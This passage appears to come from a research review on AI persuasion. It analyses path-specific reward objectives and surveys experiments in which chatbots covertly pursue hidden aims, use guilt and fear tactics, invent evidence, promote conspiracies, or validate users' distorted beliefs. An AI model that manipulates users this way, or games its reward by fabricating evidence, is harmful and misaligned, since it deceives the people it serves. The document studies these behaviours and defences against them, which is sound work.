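So 6 of the 10 points depend on Nora's reasoning and the other 4 bypass it. The test with worthless arguments is an attempt to observe the third row by keeping the message's tone while holding *R* at 0.

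The two parts may not add up to the total change. Suppose the flattery also makes Nora give more weight to whatever she concludes, which we can represent by adding *R* × *A* to the formula for *V*. The total change is now 12, but the message still contributes 6 points through reasoning alone and 4 without it. The other 2 points appear only when the message works in both ways at once, and it is unclear whether to count them as reasoning or as bypassing.

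A total effect can also be small because its parts offset each other. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports an example from an experiment with AI-made material about policy risks. In one comparison, the total effect was 0.098, too small to distinguish from zero. It consisted of 0.327 through an intermediate variable and −0.229 by other paths. Similarly, if a chatbot gave users good arguments but also made them feel guilty enough to resent it, their resentment could cancel out the effect of the arguments, and a researcher who looked only at ratings would conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

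Estimating such parts from data requires a strong assumption, because researchers can randomize who gets the message but not how readers assess it. If soft-hearted people both found the facts more convincing and raised their ratings more for other reasons, the path through reasoning would look more important than it is. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides an effect on the quality of people's work into a part that runs through document length and a part that does not, and it includes a warning that this assumption may fail. The risk is greater with Nora, because a reasoned assessment is much harder to measure than a word count.

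### Training a system to ignore some paths

Path-specific effects could also help designers prevent bypassing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from the fact that an AI system learns to do whatever gets it the most reward. A system that recommends articles may get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Designers could try to reward good changes in taste and penalise bad ones, but they would first have to specify which tastes people ought to have.

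The proposal avoids this by marking part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate". Something is delicate if the right reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do damage. In a causal graph, the system has an incentive to control a variable if some path runs from the system's action through that variable to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate the reward as if the action had no effect on the delicate part, so that the system has no incentive to change it.

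They illustrate this with a simulated agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short path. The modified agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay where he is whatever it does. On that assumption the short path is useless, so it takes the long one. If he ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

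This last detail is less reassuring in the case of a chatbot. A system trained this way would have no incentive to make Nora anxious, but it might still exploit any anxiety she already had.

Farquhar and colleagues would treat a user's preferences as delicate, so a system would get no reward for changing them, even with good arguments. We could adapt the method to Nora by rewarding the chatbot only for changes that go through her reasoning. Suppose it can send either the message above or a plainer one with better facts and no flattery. The plainer message raises *R* by 3, which raises her rating by 9 points, and has no other effect. A chatbot that maximizes the total change will send the flattering message, since 10 is more than 9. If only the path through *R* counts, it will send the plainer one, since 9 is more than 6.

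Removing an incentive does not guarantee that the effect will disappear. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends articles to users who grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it did not stop the drift. Preferences drifted somewhat even when a system chose articles at random. The method makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects on the delicate part are harmless, which is difficult to prove. Designers also have to decide which variables to put in the graph, measure things that are hard to observe, such as beliefs, and make a moral choice about what counts as delicate.

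### False evidence and shifting standards

Even if researchers could measure every path perfectly, a designer who tried to discourage flattery by giving credit only for the path through reasoning could teach the chatbot to lie. Suppose the chatbot drops the flattery and invents a veterinary study so alarming that *R* rises by 3⅓ instead of 2. Nora's rating rises by 3 × 3⅓, which is 10 points again, but now all 10 run through *R*. The fake study would therefore earn the chatbot more credit than either of its honest alternatives.

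In one sense the measurement is correct. Nora assessed what she read, like the woman whose values a liar overturns with persuasive false evidence, so the chatbot deceived her without bypassing her capacities. She may have an excuse for what she does next, but it is the ordinary excuse of not knowing the facts, which Frankfurt could accept as easily as Mele. A designer who wants to prevent manipulation in general must also check whether the evidence is true. The designer could tell Nora which claims are false and count only the part of *R* that remains, but this works only for falsehoods that somebody has discovered.

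Long conversations create a problem closer to Paul's. The 3 in the formula is the weight Nora gives to her assessment of the animals' situation. Suppose that over several months the chatbot keeps telling her that only cold people ignore animals, until this weight rises from 3 to 5. It then sends an honest message with no flattery, which raises *R* by 2. Her rating goes up by 5 × 2, or 10 points, all through her reasoning. Someone who examined only this last message would find nothing wrong with it. But at her original weight of 3, the same facts would have raised her rating by only 6 points, so the other 4 come from the earlier messages.

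Scoring each message with the user's starting values would partly fix this problem. The chatbot would then earn 6 for the honest message however much it had changed her standards, so changing them would not raise its score. In the simulation with articles, one version of the method calculated the system's score as if users still had their original preferences. Farquhar and colleagues note that the same approach appears in an earlier proposal, in which designers build a model of a person's preferences, freeze it and use it to reward the system. They recommend holding the delicate part fixed only if designers can record its initial state and expect it to change fairly little.

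Experiments can't easily show whether the repair has worked. Nora's mood after the first message may affect both how she assesses the second and how guilty she feels later. To isolate the path through her reasoning, we would need to know how she would respond if her mood affected her assessment as though she had read the first message, but affected her guilt as though she had not. No experiment can put one person in both conditions at once. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that effects over more than one step generally have this problem, though designers can calculate them in a simulation or estimate them by adding assumptions.

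Starting values can also be the wrong standard. If Nora gives more weight to animals because the chatbot recommended a book and she argued with it for weeks, she has used the capacities that bypassing skips. A score based on her old values would rate the chatbot no higher for this than for months of flattery. De Marco's suggestion about Paul points to a compromise, in which a new standard counts once she has endorsed it by standards that the chatbot did not produce. But someone would then have to apply the five tests, with their errors, to each change of standard.

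It is also unclear which moment should count as the start. If the chatbot records Nora's values only once, it will eventually be serving values she no longer holds. If it records them again before each conversation, it can shift them by one point a week without any single conversation looking suspicious. In the version of Paul's story where the scientists took ten years, they could have passed a nightly check in the same way.

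## Experiments and conversation records on AI influence

Researchers have run many experiments in which AI systems try to change what people think or do. These experiments measure fairly well how much people change, but it is much harder to tell from them what role people's own capacities for mental control played in the change.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a question about public policy, finance or health and marked a starting position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one.

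About a third of the participants then read six information cards. The others discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as getting participants to put more money into the risky fund. In one group, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive participants. The cards also favoured one side, so all participants saw a biased case.

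Afterwards the participants marked their positions again and could act on them, for instance by signing a petition or investing a small bonus. In finance, 35 per cent of the people whose cards argued against their starting position switched sides. The figure was 65 per cent when the researchers had told the model to use tactics and 62 per cent when they had given it only the goal.

Akbulut and colleagues express these differences as odds ratios. When the model had instructions to use tactics, 327 people switched and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were about 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were about 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second, before rounding either, gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that people were equally likely to switch after the conversation and after the cards.

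Each cell of the table shows the ratio for the model instructed to use tactics, then the ratio for the model given only a goal. A dagger marks ratios whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10†, 1.83† | 3.44†, 3.05† | 1.42†, 0.79 |
| Moved at least halfway to the extreme of their own side | 1.46†, 1.39† | 4.76†, 3.53† | 1.04, 0.73† |
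| Agreed to a first step, such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser | 1.34†, 1.25† | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.52†, 1.38† | 1.16, 1.02 |

Asking the model to use the tactics made surprisingly little difference to the outcomes. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of eight listed tactics in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when the researchers had asked for tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any policy outcome, and they differed significantly on only one finance outcome.

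People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned another group. These are only correlations. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the model may have turned to them when someone was already resisting.

The group that received over three times as many manipulative replies didn't change more, as it should have if the tactics worked mainly by bypassing people's judgment. So most of the model's advantage over the cards on policy probably came from something both versions did. A conversation can answer objections and clear up misunderstandings, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it helped people engage with the technical details of the finance task. That would be ordinary persuasion. But both versions also argued for one side while hiding their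 goal, and even the version given only a goal used some manipulative tactics, so the comparison can't show the effect of honest argument alone.

The instructions did make a difference in the health conversations. When the model had been told to use tactics, 55 per cent of people switched sides, against 41 per cent when it had only the goal and 46 per cent with the cards. The tactics may not explain the difference, because participants also rated the model as more knowledgeable in the first group (3.32 out of 5, against 2.78). The instruction not to invent anything may have left the other version with less to say. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so there is no record of how often the model used them in health.

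Participants were poor judges of what the model was doing. On average, they rated it 3.70 out of 5 for giving them a balanced and objective view of the policy when it had only the goal, and 3.50 when it had instructions to manipulate them.

### Counting tactics in everyday advice

Eight tactics may be too few, or political and financial questions may be too unlike the ones people usually bring to a chatbot. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary requests for advice, using a list of 17 tactics from their PUPPET framework. They recorded 1,035 conversations between volunteers and OpenAI's GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing or how to cope with loneliness. In most conversations the model had a hidden aim, sometimes harmful and sometimes benign. If someone asked about investing, the aim might be to get them to take bigger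 risks.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how strongly they believed a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. When the hidden aim was harmful, the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high.

Shen and colleagues then applied automated detectors from four earlier projects to the transcripts and compared the results with how much each person had changed. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the change, which is effectively zero. The ninth, a rating from 1 to 5 of how persuasive the model had been overall, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation.

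Manipulative tactics may still have an effect. When two trained people labelled the tactics in a sample of these conversations, they chose the same label only 55 per cent of the time. If people can't agree on what counts as a guilt trip, a detector's guilt score will contain many errors, and it could fail to predict belief change even if guilt trips matter a great deal. Akbulut and colleagues had a similar problem. Their AI judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to be difficult.

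The transcripts do contain some information about how people will change. Shen and colleagues gave four language models each conversation and the person's starting rating, then asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Part of this correlation may come from the starting rating alone, since someone who begins at 95 has more room to move down than up. Even so, a general impression of a conversation seems to predict its effect better than a tally of tactics does, though neither shows whether the person was reasoning well.

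Tests without human participants can produce very different results. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, had 13 language models advise a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, in 1,000 scenarios. A version of GPT-4o also scored each dialogue for 15 manipulative strategies. The simulated user tended to keep less of its independent judgment when the total manipulation score was higher, with a correlation of about −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario.

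Averaging removes the differences between individual conversations, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. A simulated user may also give in because its script describes a vulnerable person, and a judge from the same family of models may find this convincing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that such users may not resist the way real people do. Simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent.

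### Telling people while it happens

Researchers can reveal the tactics and see whether people's beliefs still change, rather than asking whether tactics predict belief change. Smith, Eslami and colleagues did this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, if any, and which aim it would serve.

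About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which made this plan visible. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under every reply that used a tactic. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might be influencing them and what the chatbot's goal was.

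People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. People with the interface also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in the beliefs they ended up with.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to applying Christman's test. Most of the change evidently depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was doing. One explanation is that the tactics normally bypass people's judgment, and that the tags prompted people to use it.

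But the interface also revealed the chatbot's motive, which is a reason to distrust its advice however good its arguments are. If Nora learned that her vet earned a commission on a brand of pet food, she would trust the vet's recommendation less, even if she had assessed it well before she knew about the commission. On this explanation, the 12-point difference comes from deceiving people about a motive. That deception gives them the ordinary excuse of ignorance and has little to do with bypassing.

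Smith and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because their participants saw tactics and motives together. An experiment could show some people only the tactics and others only the motive. It could also put the same warnings on an honest assistant's replies. If people then rejected good advice just as firmly, the interface would be making them suspicious rather than helping them judge the advice.

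Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages that participants with the interface sent to the chatbot. In 40.5 per cent of the messages, participants went along with the conversation. In 28.4 per cent, they argued with what the chatbot had said, for instance by questioning its logic or giving a counterexample. They challenged its motives in only 4.6 per cent. Many of these participants were therefore weighing the advice and not just dismissing it. But the researchers did not classify messages from the group without the interface, so we don't know whether the interface made anyone argue more.

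They also revealed the hidden aim to both groups at the end. Participants then thought less of the advice, but they did not rate the original belief again. A second rating would have shown whether people who had already changed their minds wanted to change back. That is closer to Christman's test than whether people resist a change while it is happening.

The interface also has a practical weakness. It worked because the chatbot disclosed its own plans, and a company that wanted to manipulate its users would be very unlikely to allow that. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance.

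### Facts, true and false

The listed tactics explain little of what makes these systems persuasive. The best-supported explanation is the amount of information they provide. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue with people about British political issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that this research covered nearly 77,000 people, 707 issues and 19 models. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a static message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52 per cent more when GPT-4.5 did. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

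The most persuasive chatbots offered the most facts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the chatbots that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

A later set of experiments supports the same explanation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including championship debaters, across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the humans chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of £1,000. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length, so the AI's advantage seems to come largely from delivering more information faster. The advantage also extended to people's actions, as the AI was nearly three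 times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

This seems reassuring at first. People can assess facts, and someone who donates after learning what a charity does has used her capacities in the normal way. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

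But people may not check the facts they get. If a chatbot makes twenty claims in a minute, a reader might check two and believe the rest because there are so many. The number of claims would affect her much as a confident tone does. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues count burying relevant information under irrelevant information as a way to bypass reason, and a large number of facts could also bypass it. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the quality of the facts while keeping their number constant.

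Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, came close to doing this. They had 3,996 Americans each talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for or against the theory, and the researchers allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and debunking was not consistently more effective than promoting. People whose model promoted the theory rated the model as more informative than did people whose model debunked it.

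So a person's judgment does not reliably filter out falsehoods in a single conversation. But people still seem to have used their judgment, so the results fit deception better than bypassing. When the researchers told the model to provide only accurate information, it became far less able to promote conspiracies. If it had persuaded people mainly through its tone and fluency, this restriction should have mattered much less. Later corrections also reversed the effect, as we would expect if people had believed the theory because of what they took to be evidence.

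Accuracy is not enough to prevent this, because a chatbot can mislead people by leaving things out. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) makes this point when describing experiments in which chatbots campaigned for presidential candidates. In the American experiment, supporters of Kamala Harris who talked to a chatbot campaigning for Donald Trump moved almost four points out of 100 towards him. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also covers this experiment. A campaigning chatbot has no reason to mention its candidate's failures, so a voter can weigh every fact it gives her correctly and still reach a conclusion she would have rejected after hearing both sides.

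### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these conversations, people had agreed to discuss a topic as part of an experiment. In ordinary use, a chatbot can try to change a user's mind about a subject only when it comes up, and the user can end the conversation when she gets bored. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use.

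Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same, then had a single conversation in which an AI system openly tried to persuade them.

One open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

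The covert chatbot took eight weeks to shift opinion by about one point on a single policy, and that is a shift in opinion rather than in the standards by which people judge policies. This also offers some comfort to anyone worried that a chatbot could shift Nora's values by one point a week without her noticing.

The result does not show that hidden influence is weaker than an equal amount of open influence. Economic policy may have come up only rarely in the covert chats, whereas the open conversation was about nothing else. We also can't learn much about bypassing from the comparison, because the covert chatbot still presented arguments, which users could weigh even though they didn't know why they were getting them. A chatbot that spent eight weeks making people feel guilty or dependent might influence them more or less, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

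### What people hand over to Claude

Experiments with assigned goals can't show what happens when people use AI systems for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

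Because a transcript rarely shows somebody's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for these problems. A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each problem. For value judgments, the rating depended on how much the user delegated. Occasionally asking for Claude's opinion counted as mild, while systematically handing over moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance", counted as severe.

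Severe potential was rare. It was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, and the rates for value judgments and actions were also between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

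The ratings are approximate. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" is within one level of three of the four.

In the worrying conversations, Claude usually confirmed what the user already thought. It told some people that their families or the government really were persecuting them, and it called others' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story. Many users sought this confirmation and built on it. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average.

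None of this is much like what the psychologists did to Sally. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is a narcissist has chosen whom to consult, and she can reject the answer. If she accepts it and leaves him, she may have relied too much on poor advice, as people also do with friends, but few would say that she isn't responsible for leaving. Sharma and colleagues also make clear that their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. Someone can be disempowered in their sense while all her capacities for mental control work normally, so their rates don't measure bypassing.

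They also looked for evidence that the potential had led to actual harm. Signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 of them. Signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values appeared in 0.018 per cent, or about 270. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". They still had enough of their own values to condemn what they had done.

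Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actually distorted value judgments in 1.5 million conversations, which would suggest a rate below about one in 500,000 if their method caught every case. But the method relied on signs such as regret or resentment within the same conversation, and they note that people may not realise that anything has happened, or may not go back to the chatbot to complain.

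The signs that the researchers were looking for are also less likely to appear the more completely an influence changes someone's values. Sally and Sadie, for example, were not alienated from their new values, so neither would have told Claude that she regretted anything.

### From single beliefs to whole sets of values

Some of the attitudes in these experiments may count as values in Mele's thin sense. Someone who comes to favour a charity and gives it money probably values its work. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. None of the experiments changed the rest of a person's values along with the one they measured.

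That difference matters more than the size of the effects. A participant whom Gemini talked into the risky fund still had whatever caution she brought to the experiment and could use it to reconsider. At most she resembles Judith or Carl, who still had their own values, rather than Paul, who had only implanted values to judge by.

Researchers could look for larger changes with tools they already have. Shen and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about moral values and life goals, but only before the conversation, so that the model could tailor its advice. Repeating the questionnaires after months of use would show whether a user's broader priorities had changed. Researchers could also ask the user about something the chatbot had never discussed. If Nora's new concern for pigs also changed what she thought about hunting or medical research, she would have started using it as a standard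 for judging other things, as Paul did with his love for his children.

The experiments were also short. Most measured people minutes after one conversation, and the longest lasted eight weeks. Sharma and colleagues covered far more conversations but analyzed each one separately, so they could not detect a change that developed over a year of conversations. Nobody asked whether participants who invested or donated under an AI system's influence were less responsible for doing so. Researchers could easily study this by showing the transcripts to other people and asking them, as researchers have done with stories about Sally and Bill.

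Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because they thought it indefensible to cause participants real harm, and an ethics committee would surely refuse an experiment modelled on Sally's case, which would mean replacing someone's values on purpose. Researchers could instead follow people who already confide in chatbots every day and compare them with people who don't. But people who choose to do so may be lonely, newly divorced or already rethinking their lives, so their values might have changed without the chatbot.
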